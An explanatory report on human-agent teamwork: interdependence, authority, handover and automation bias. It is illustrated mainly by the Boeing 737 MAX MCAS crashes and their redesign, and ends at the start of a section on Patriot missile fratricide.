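# Critical failures in teams of people and autonomous agents, and how managing their interaction can prevent them

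## What a human-agent team is, and what it means to manage its interaction

A person who owns a robot vacuum cleaner shares the cleaning with it. The person picks up cables and socks, shuts the doors to rooms it shouldn't enter and empties the dust bin. The machine works out a route and vacuums the floor. If the person forgets a cable, it wraps around the brush and stops the machine. If the machine gets stuck under a bed and sends no message, the person comes home to a dirty floor.

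An agent is a machine or program that takes in information, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with some independence. The vacuum cleaner, an autopilot and a program that edits files on a company's servers are all agents. Some researchers, such as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, reserve the word for systems that perceive, reason and act. The wider definition is more useful for studying failures, because simple control software can take over a task and hurt people without any real reasoning.

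A human-agent team consists of at least one person and one agent who depend on each other to complete a shared task. Researchers disagree about the minimum size. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies accepts a team of one person and one machine. In *There is No "AI" in Teams* (2021), Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues require three members, two of them human, because they argue that a third member changes how everyone in the group interacts. They may well be right about groups, but their minimum would exclude a driver alone in a partly automated car, so this report uses a minimum of two.

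### What it means to depend on each other

In a team, what each member does depends on what the others do. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of two musicians who play the same piece at the same time in separate rooms. They are not playing a duet, because neither's playing depends on the other's. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) divides this interdependence into two kinds. A hard dependency is one the task cannot do without, as when a vacuum cleaner cannot lift a cable and needs someone to move it. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do better, such as a message that the dust bin is nearly full. Johnson and colleagues suspect that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, though this is an observation rather than a measured result.

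Solving one dependency tends to create another. For example, a blind person needs help finding the way, and a guide dog provides it, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, when an automated agent takes over a person's task, the person has to keep track of the agent.

Interaction management means handling these dependencies, partly during design and partly during the job. It involves five decisions, and each provides a question to ask about any failure.

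- Authority is the right and the practical ability to take a given decision or action. Who holds it at each moment? An owner has every right to keep a vacuum cleaner out of the study, but lacks the ability if the app has no way to mark a room. An approval step, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent, is one way to divide authority.
- Visibility: what can each side see of the other's condition, plans and limits?
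- Communication: when does each side speak or ask, and can whoever receives the message do anything about it?
- Handover is the passing of control from agent to person or from person to agent. Who starts it, how long does it take, and what does the receiving side know at that moment?
- Stopping and undoing: can a person halt the agent halfway through an action, and can anyone reverse what it has already done? An enforced limit, meaning a restriction in permissions or hardware that the agent cannot override, is much stronger than an instruction. A shut door is an enforced limit. A request to stay out of the study is not.

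*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) divides the subject differently, listing a code of conduct, delegation, autonomy and control, intelligibility, common ground, and offering and requesting help. Most of these topics fit under the five headings, but the list has no separate entry for stopping and undoing, which needs one where an agent can do serious damage before anybody objects.

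### Common ground and the requirements of joint activity

Klein and colleagues based their account of teamwork on the linguist Herbert Clark's study of conversation, and also drew on relay races, road traffic and American football coaching. They found that team members in all these settings must be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and have enough common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that members share and know they share. For example, a relay runner can shout just "stick" because the next runner already knows to hold out a hand for the baton.

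The three requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. The parties to it compromise a little on their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and give notice before they drop out. A convoy of two cars shows what happens with and without this agreement. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. If the two agree on this directly, Alice slows down, avoids tricky shortcuts and signals before she goes off alone. If a third person arranges it and Bob is unsure whether Alice ever agreed, he may see her turn into side streets, decide that she is lost and give up. Or Bob may take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he now knows his way. Both interpretations are sensible, but each depends on an assumption that the other driver does not share.

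This is why Klein and colleagues treat common ground as something the parties continually test and repair, rather than a stock of facts. It starts with what they know beforehand, grows through the events they experience together, and must be updated as the work changes. Some of those events permanently rule out options. For example, a surgeon cannot undo a cut, so a colleague who arrives late needs to know what has been cut.

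Can a machine take part in any of this? Klein and colleagues require that the parties intend to work together, and it is doubtful that a vacuum cleaner intends anything. But its designer can still build in the obligations that the compact imposes, beginning with a message when the machine stops work. In 2004 several of the same researchers turned the requirements into ten challenges for builders of agents, which Johnson and colleagues later took up. An agent should

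1. enter into the compact;
2. hold an adequate model of the other members;
3. be predictable;
4. accept direction;
5. reveal its status and intentions;
6. interpret the signals of others;
7. negotiate goals;
8. plan collaboratively;
9. help to manage attention;
10. keep down the cost of all this coordination.

The last two are in tension with the fifth, because an agent that reports everything it does makes its status clear but tells its teammates more than they can follow.

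Johnson and colleagues reduce most of the list to three properties that an engineer can design for. Observability means being able to see what a teammate is doing, predictability means being able to foresee what it will do, and directability means being able to change what it does. Both people and agents need these properties in their teammates. A car that hands control to its driver must be able to detect whether the driver is awake, just as the driver must know that the car is handing over control. To show what happens when these properties are missing, Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists who sent commands to a robot in a desert. Because the scientists could not watch the robot carry out the commands, they lacked the context to tell one kind of problem from another and wondered why it had made certain decisions.

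The aim is to provide enough of each property for the dependencies at hand, rather than as much as possible, because surplus information can do as much harm as missing information.

### Why a single scale of automation falls short

Engineers had an older and simpler way to describe the division of work. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that most people cite. In paraphrase:

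1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
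10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The scale shows that there are many steps between manual work and full automation. At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. But the scale doesn't fully describe a team. A robot vacuum cleaner is near the top of the scale when it chooses a route and at the bottom when someone has to empty its bin, so a single rating for the whole machine means little. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this problem themselves by rating four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

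The word "autonomy" also has two meanings. In an earlier paper, also titled *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can manage a task by itself, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The ten levels measure only self-directedness. The same level could therefore include an agent that is dangerous because it has more freedom than it can handle and one that wastes people's time because it isn't allowed to do all it can.

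Another part of the interaction is what the person can see. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on this with 24 students in Delft. Each student worked with a software agent to deliver coloured blocks in a set order in a simulated building of nine rooms. Neither could see the other, or the blocks in other rooms. The agent's autonomy increased across four conditions. In the first, the student ordered every small step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. In the second, one command covered several steps. In the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour. In the fourth, the student only had to tell it to achieve the goal. The agent never made a mistake in its own task and reported only that it had finished.

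More autonomy made the agent less demanding to work with, as people expect of automation, but also harder to follow. In the fourth condition, the agent got in the student's way at doorways far more often than in any other, and the two players wasted time holding blocks of the same colour. Five of the ten blocks that went astray did so in this condition. Only 17 percent of the students thought the team performed best in the fourth condition, while 63 percent chose the third.

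The evidence is only suggestive, because just ten blocks were lost and the differences in completion time were not statistically significant. The experimenters also deliberately left out nearly all communication, so they tested autonomy without support for coordination. A fully autonomous agent that announced "I am fetching the red one" might have done much better than the silent one. Both would have the same level of autonomy, so that level alone could not explain such a difference.

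David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend the scale, according to the National Academies committee. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers test systematically how automation affects people, and that designers have to choose a level whether they like the concept or not. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning stress the gap between what such models predict and what operators do in real, complex systems, and note that Kaber acknowledges it. On balance, the scale answers part of the question about authority, touches on communication, and does not address handover or undoing.

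Under adjustable autonomy, the level can change during a task, so that the agent decides more or less for itself. The office-assistant system Electric Elves chose the level by calculation. Either the person or the agent can make the change. A person who makes it can prepare for it, but may be too busy to make it when it matters. The committee cites a review by Gloria Calhoun that generally favours leaving the change to the person, though it rests on a limited set of studies.

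### The ironies of automation

Combining a high level of automation with a person on hand for emergencies is harder than it sounds. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from cockpits. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with the hard parts.

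The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation undermines the ability to do either. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, and an operator who has not been controlling the plant has no up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over when an alarm sounds has no time to do this, even though the plant is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual.

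Watching is no easier, since laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. More fundamentally, if the computer is there because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear by what standard, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

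The operators may feel all this themselves. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

According to the National Academies committee, later research has mostly supported the argument. One finding is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results in normal operation but can worsen them when something fails. A related danger is automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without checking it as much as the situation requires. On Bainbridge's account, this is closer to what anyone would do after a machine has been right for months than to a failing of character, and telling people to pay more attention will not change it much. Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand or on a simulator, alarms, and displays that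 show what the process should be doing. The most successful systems, which almost never need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

### The time budget

Whether a person can rescue a situation depends in the end on arithmetic. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can avoid the harm any longer. Human rescue can work only if

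time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available.

Suppose one person in a farm office is watching four driverless tractors on screens. One tractor, moving at 3 metres per second, is heading for a ditch that is missing from its map. Its camera detects the edge from 36 metres away, and an alarm tone sounds at once. The tractor needs 6 metres to stop, so the person has 30 metres, or 10 seconds, to press stop. The person is looking at another screen and needs 4 seconds to find out which tractor set off the alarm, 5 more to decide whether the dark band ahead is a ditch or a shadow, and 3 to open the right menu and press stop. This takes 12 seconds in total, so the tractor goes into the ditch even though the person was awake, competent and trying.

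Changing the interaction changes the total time. If the alarm names the tractor and brings its picture to the front, noticing might take 2 seconds and understanding 3. The total falls to 8 seconds, and the tractor stops 6 metres short. If the software then waits 3 seconds before sounding the alarm, to reduce false alarms, the total rises to 11, which cancels the benefit of the better screen. If the tractor instead halves its speed whenever the camera sees something odd, the time available grows to about 20 seconds, and even the clumsy first version is fast enough. The tractor could also brake by itself, but it would then stop for shadows too.

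Someone who usually needs 8 seconds will sometimes need 12, so a design that leaves barely enough time on average will fail fairly often. The National Academies committee proposes a related measure for the machine's part: the time an AI system takes to resolve its uncertainty, divided by the time available, which should stay far below 1. The tractor's 3 seconds of double-checking give a ratio of 0.3, but adding the 8 seconds that the person needs brings the total to 11 seconds, more than the 10 available.

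Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators can handle somewhat slower failures with responses they have practised until they are automatic. They have time to work out what is going on only when the process can run safely without intervention for several minutes. With software agents, the time available depends heavily on the agent's settings. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from 695 incidents that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between the points at which it involves the user.

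### The dispute over the word "teammate"

People now commonly call such a system a teammate. Sarkar (2023) describes delegates at a 2022 conference on human-computer interaction hailing AI systems as "teammates". Software-industry analysts at RedMonk say the phrase "AI teammate" has dominated the marketing of workplace AI tools for years. The company Asana sells a product line under that name.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to call a machine a "teammate", because the word implies a companion that designers cannot deliver, and users end up misled or disappointed. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* includes a warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that people who treat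 human-like robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, form wrong beliefs about what they are suitable for, and expect them to bear responsibility. That last expectation matters most after an accident, because a machine that misses a warning cannot answer for it as a human colleague can. Talk of a teammate's error can also draw attention away from the people who built the machine, set its limits or put it to work.

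Whether machines can take part in trust is also disputed. Carter-Browne and colleagues discuss the argument that they cannot, because trust requires both parties to suffer if it breaks down. They reply that a machine can estimate how reliable a partner is, which is part of trusting, and that it takes a risk whenever it relies on input it cannot check. They concede that it has no emotional trust. The reply seems to use the word "risk" loosely, since a failed task does not harm the machine. However, their advice that an AI system should present itself as an AI system and be frank about its limits does not depend on that reply.

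The National Academies committee defends the team metaphor because it leads designers to consider backup, shared understanding and changing roles, which the word "tool" leaves out. An agent that acts by itself needs an account of what its user is doing, whereas a rifle or a map does not. The committee rejects the idea that team membership implies equal authority or responsibility, pointing out that military units have long worked with animals without treating them as soldiers' equals. It also notes wide agreement among researchers that a human should be in charge. However, its case rests on what teamwork requires, not on a comparison of machines designed as team members with machines designed as tools.

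Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the argument over the word "team" "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. They have a point, because Shneiderman and the committee want much the same machine, one that a person can understand and overrule. But changing the word does not answer the objection about responsibility. "Team", in the narrow sense of people and agents who depend on each other, is safe enough to use as long as the answer to who has authority is always a person or an organisation, and takes into account what they were in fact able to do.

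## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic system the pilots had not been told about

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. MCAS was a very simple agent that took in a sensor reading, applied a rule and moved part of the tail without the pilots' approval. The first crew's manuals and training did not mention it.

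### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and their new housings tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. This increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules do not allow the pitch controls to get lighter as a stall approaches, so Boeing needed a way to counter the nose-up push. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, Boeing also needed the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

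MCAS worked through the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's angle sets the trim, which is the pitch the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls on the control column. Pilots normally adjust it with electric switches on the control wheel. In the version that Boeing first delivered, MCAS adjusted it as follows:

1. While a pilot flew by hand with the flaps up, a flight computer monitored the angle of attack. The aircraft had two such computers and two sensors, but only one computer was in charge on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.
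2. If the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS trimmed the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at low speed. At the normal rate this took about nine seconds.
3. If the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped and reset.
5. Five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again if the reading was still high, with a fresh allowance of up to 2.5 degrees.

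MCAS was designed to restart on the assumption that pilots who trim will fully reverse its nose-down trim. If they reverse only part of it, the next activation starts with the stabiliser already partly nose-down, and two full activations without correction are enough to reach the stabiliser's nose-down limit. The cycle normally ends when the nose drops and the angle of attack falls, but if the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the cycle continues however far the nose drops.

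On other 737s, pulling back on the column cuts off any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing also had to disable this familiar protection when MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop MCAS with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, which removed power from the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew had to trim by turning wheels by hand.

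In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. That month it also began discussing with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older model. Boeing argued that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flight and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

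### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX whose captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. US investigators and Boeing later used a deliberately misaligned sensor to confirm that a test after installation should reveal an error of that size. However, the engineer in Denpasar recorded no test values and offered as evidence photographs of a different aircraft.

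That night a crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. As it left the ground, the captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for about 96 minutes. Alerts then showed that the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed, and later that their altitude displays did too. The captain worked out that his own display was wrong and had the first officer fly. While the captain reached for the handbook, a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat saw that the aircraft was diving.

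Each time the first officer trimmed the nose up and let go, the trim ran back down, until the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which 737 pilots memorise a procedure, and used the cutout switches to turn off power to the electric trim. By then 3 minutes and 40 seconds had passed and MCAS had activated 12 times. A few minutes later the captain turned the power back on, saw the nose-down trim return almost at once, and turned the power off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. KNKT calls the decision to continue to the destination highly unusual.

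The next crew did not receive the information that had saved this flight. The captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light in the aircraft's log, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, considered the problem solved and released the aircraft. The captain also filed an online safety report, which mentioned the trim running the wrong way. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

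A missing alert made this worse. Boeing had specified a message, AOA DISAGREE, that should appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which only about a fifth of airlines bought. Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT concludes that if the message had appeared, the captain would most likely have written it in the log, and the matching maintenance task would have led the engineer to check the sensor.

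### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October. The cockpit recorder picked up no conversation about the previous flight's faults. At 6:20:35 the stick shaker started, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings.

At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS ran for about 10 seconds, moving the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units (a unit is one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. After another automatic input of eight seconds, the crew extended the flaps further, and for almost two minutes the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down only in bursts of a second or two. Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS, which could run only with the flaps up. A pilot who knew this could have left them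 out and returned to the airport. The crew had not been told about MCAS and retracted the flaps, and at 6:25:27 it started again.

KNKT's timeline lists 26 activations in the remaining six and a half minutes. The captain countered the first 21, each within about seven seconds, and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer was busy with the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain had asked for its memorised steps at 6:21:37, but the first officer did not start reading the checklist until 6:25:17. The pilots had told air traffic control of a "flight control problem" but had not declared an emergency, and controllers issued eight heading changes. Neither pilot turned to the runaway stabiliser checklist, the only one that leads to the cutout switches.

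At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning the constant need to trim. KNKT could not establish why he didn't mention it. He may have been overloaded, may not have noticed how much he was trimming, or may have thought the need was obvious. The first officer, who had been reading rather than watching the flight path, took control six seconds later. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, and the first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim. The captain had usually given three to seven seconds. MCAS activated four more times. The trim fell to 0.3 units, almost the nose-down limit, while the first officer pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds (47 kg). The rules allow a design to demand at most 75 pounds of a pilot. The recording ended at 6:31:54, one minute after the handover.

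The crew had more than nine minutes between the system's first activation and the crash, well over twice as long as the previous crew had needed. That was enough time for a crew that recognised the fault, but this crew spent it dealing with the symptoms. The one pilot who had found a way to keep the aircraft flying then handed over the controls without explaining the method.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

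After the Lion Air crash, MAX pilots worldwide learned about MCAS. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Other regulators, including Ethiopia's, followed, but Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that pilots received instructions without formal training.

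NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, summarises what happened on 10 March 2019, drawing on Ethiopia's preliminary findings. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker went off, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution light came on. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the sequence ran as follows:

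- MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed up, but recovered only part of the movement.
- Five seconds after the captain let go, MCAS ran again. The captain countered this second movement in full, which still left the shortfall from the first.
- The pilots discussed the cutout switches and, shortly afterwards, apparently used them. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but neither could the electric switches on the control wheel. The crew had to keep pulling to stay level and, according to the preliminary findings that KNKT cites, found that trimming by hand was not working.
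- About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric switches, so somebody had probably restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS ran once more and the aircraft pitched down.

The recorder shows four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser, compared with more than two dozen commands on Lion Air 610. The main difference was that this crew identified the right procedure. The procedure stopped MCAS but did not reverse the stabiliser movement MCAS had already caused, and the only quick way to reverse it was to restore the power that MCAS also used.

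### The assumption about pilot response

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. US safety assessment starts by grading each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how much protection the system needs. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. That grade meant that the detailed analyses that search for single points of failure weren't required, and that MCAS could rely on one sensor.

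The grade depended on how the pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise unwanted trim, respond within three seconds, pull back on the column without unusual skill or strength, and promptly use the trim to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised runaway procedure if the trim kept running. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to counter each in turn.

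The three-second assumption was partly right. On both Lion Air flights the pilots pulled on the column within about three seconds. But on the accident flight the captain took 10 seconds to use the trim switches after the first MCAS activation and eight after the second. Neither Lion Air crew consistently trimmed away all the force on the column, and the crew that landed safely needed 220 seconds to identify the fault. A single figure of three seconds could not have described both the reflex of pulling back and the diagnosis of the fault. KNKT also points out that the pilots were reacting to a heavy column, not to MCAS, which they had no means of recognising.

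The MCAS fault didn't look like the runaway stabiliser described in the procedure. A runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped, could be overridden with the pilot's trim switches, and restarted after a pause. The trim wheels spin audibly when the stabiliser moves, but the rattle of the stick shaker may have drowned them out. Boeing did not reteach the runaway stabiliser procedure to pilots moving to the MAX.

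Simulator tests could have exposed these difficulties, but Boeing simulated the failure by moving the stabiliser directly, without the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots faced unwanted trim with no stick shaker and no disagreeing displays. The NTSB regards this as the central flaw, because the false reading that triggered MCAS also triggered those distractions. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone tested the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement in the simulator, but it states clearly that nobody tested repeated activations caused by a false reading.

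A failure graded major may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and one graded hazardous only once in 10 million. KNKT estimates that sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, which meets the first limit but not the second. That estimate rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing recorded 25 false stall warnings in more than 240 million hours of 737 flight, most of them caused by these sensors, which gives a rate very close to the stricter limit. The failure rate alone therefore might not have ruled out a single sensor, even if the failure had been graded hazardous. But that grade would also have required detailed failure analyses, which KNKT thinks would have shown how much depended on one sensor.

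### The argument that the pilots were to blame

The best evidence against the pilots of Lion Air 610 is that another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the night before. Their training records also count against them. The first officer had repeated trouble with aircraft handling and with choosing checklists, and extra briefings from the airline had not fixed it. The captain's records contained remarks about teamwork. The airline had also kept flying the aircraft with recurring instrument faults, contrary to its own rules.

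Official investigators disagreed about the cause of the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US investigators had argued in comments on the draft, quoted by Aviation Week, that good crew management under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. The Ethiopian bureau left those comments out, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which is unusual. The NTSB also called the bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed operators four months before the crash. France's investigators sided with the Americans, and the summary on BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*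 lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

Yet the same US agency had already explained why pilot error does not excuse the design. Its 2019 report found that all three crews, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The report cites a view widely shared among specialists that an aircraft system should limit the consequences of any human error. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and the experience of pilots facing many alarms at once. He also stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. KNKT spreads responsibility more widely, in a report that lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*) and criticises the crew's coordination as well as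 Boeing and the FAA.

The comparison with the previous night's crew is weaker than it looks, because that crew had a third pilot to watch the aircraft and its captain had talked to the engineer about the new sensor before departure. Even so, the system activated 12 times before the crew dealt with the problem. A more skilled crew could probably have saved either of the lost aircraft. But Boeing had justified using a single sensor on the grounds that ordinary crews would cope, and that justification fails if only a better crew could.

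### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. In October 2019, Boeing said the revised MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never trim further than a pilot could overcome with the column. Boeing also promised revised manuals and pilot training, and software that would make the AOA DISAGREE message work on every aircraft.

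Most of these changes affect what the pilots and MCAS can each do, and what each can see of the other. The original limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, so repeated activations gave MCAS almost unlimited authority over the trim. Under the new rules, its total authority is smaller than the pilot's. An automatic system can safely take control from a pilot, as ground-collision avoidance does on some fighter aircraft, but MCAS did so using data from only one sensor and with no limit on how many times it could activate.

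The flight data allow a rough judgement of what each change would have done alone.

| Change | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | Prevents the crash: the readings differed by 21 degrees, so MCAS never starts | Prevents the crash: the readings differed by 59 degrees |
| One activation per event | Very probably prevents it: the captain coped with the first activation | Probably prevents it: neither the second activation nor the final one happens |
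| A limit the column can overcome | Probably prevents it: the first officer's pull is enough to hold the nose up | Probably prevents it, though the crew still has to pull |
| Working AOA DISAGREE message | Probably prevents it a day early, through the maintenance log | Unlikely to prevent it: the message had no crew action attached |
| Manuals and training | May well prevent it: the crew could leave the flaps out or use the cutout switches | Written instructions did not prevent it; simulator practice might have |

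Of the three software limits, comparing the sensors helps most, although it cannot show which of two readings is right. When the readings differ, MCAS stays off, which is tolerable because the aircraft needs it only in unusual, nose-high flight. The comparison would not help if both sensors failed in the same way, but the other two limits cover that case. None of the three stops a false stick shaker warning or corrects a false airspeed reading, so a crew with a bad sensor would still face a few noisy and confusing minutes, but the aircraft would not also be trimming itself towards the ground.

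### Changes to the certification rules

Fixing MCAS did not change the process that had approved it, which the NTSB noted was still in use for new aircraft. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was that Boeing should reassess the MAX, considering every alert that might accompany a failure to which it had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The NTSB wanted the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, rules requiring those methods, and cockpit tools that direct a crew to the most urgent action when several alarms sound at once. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the existing ways of assessing human error in a design were not very satisfactory.

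Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times, and it required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, mainly covering hidden faults that leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster. Manufacturers can still count a pilot's response as part of the protection against a failure, but after the MAX crashes it is much harder to defend a response time that nobody has tested with all the alarms sounding.

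## Patriot missiles in 2003 and an AI-assisted intelligence report in 2026

The pilots of Lion Air 610 were fighting a system they had never heard of, but people can also fail because they know a machine well and trust it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the Patriot system falsely reported enemy missiles. In 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to question the system's report, while the people who handled the report about the ship had far longer and still almost missed the error.

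Both cases involve automation bias, or too little checking of a machine's output. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a closed road. It can also lead them to fail to act without a prompt, as when a driver misses a turn because the app stayed silent. In both military cases, people acted on wrong advice.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

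Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The classes include ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so they threaten the Patriot battery itself.

The battery can also send a radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A correct code is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't answer either, silence is only weak evidence of an enemy.

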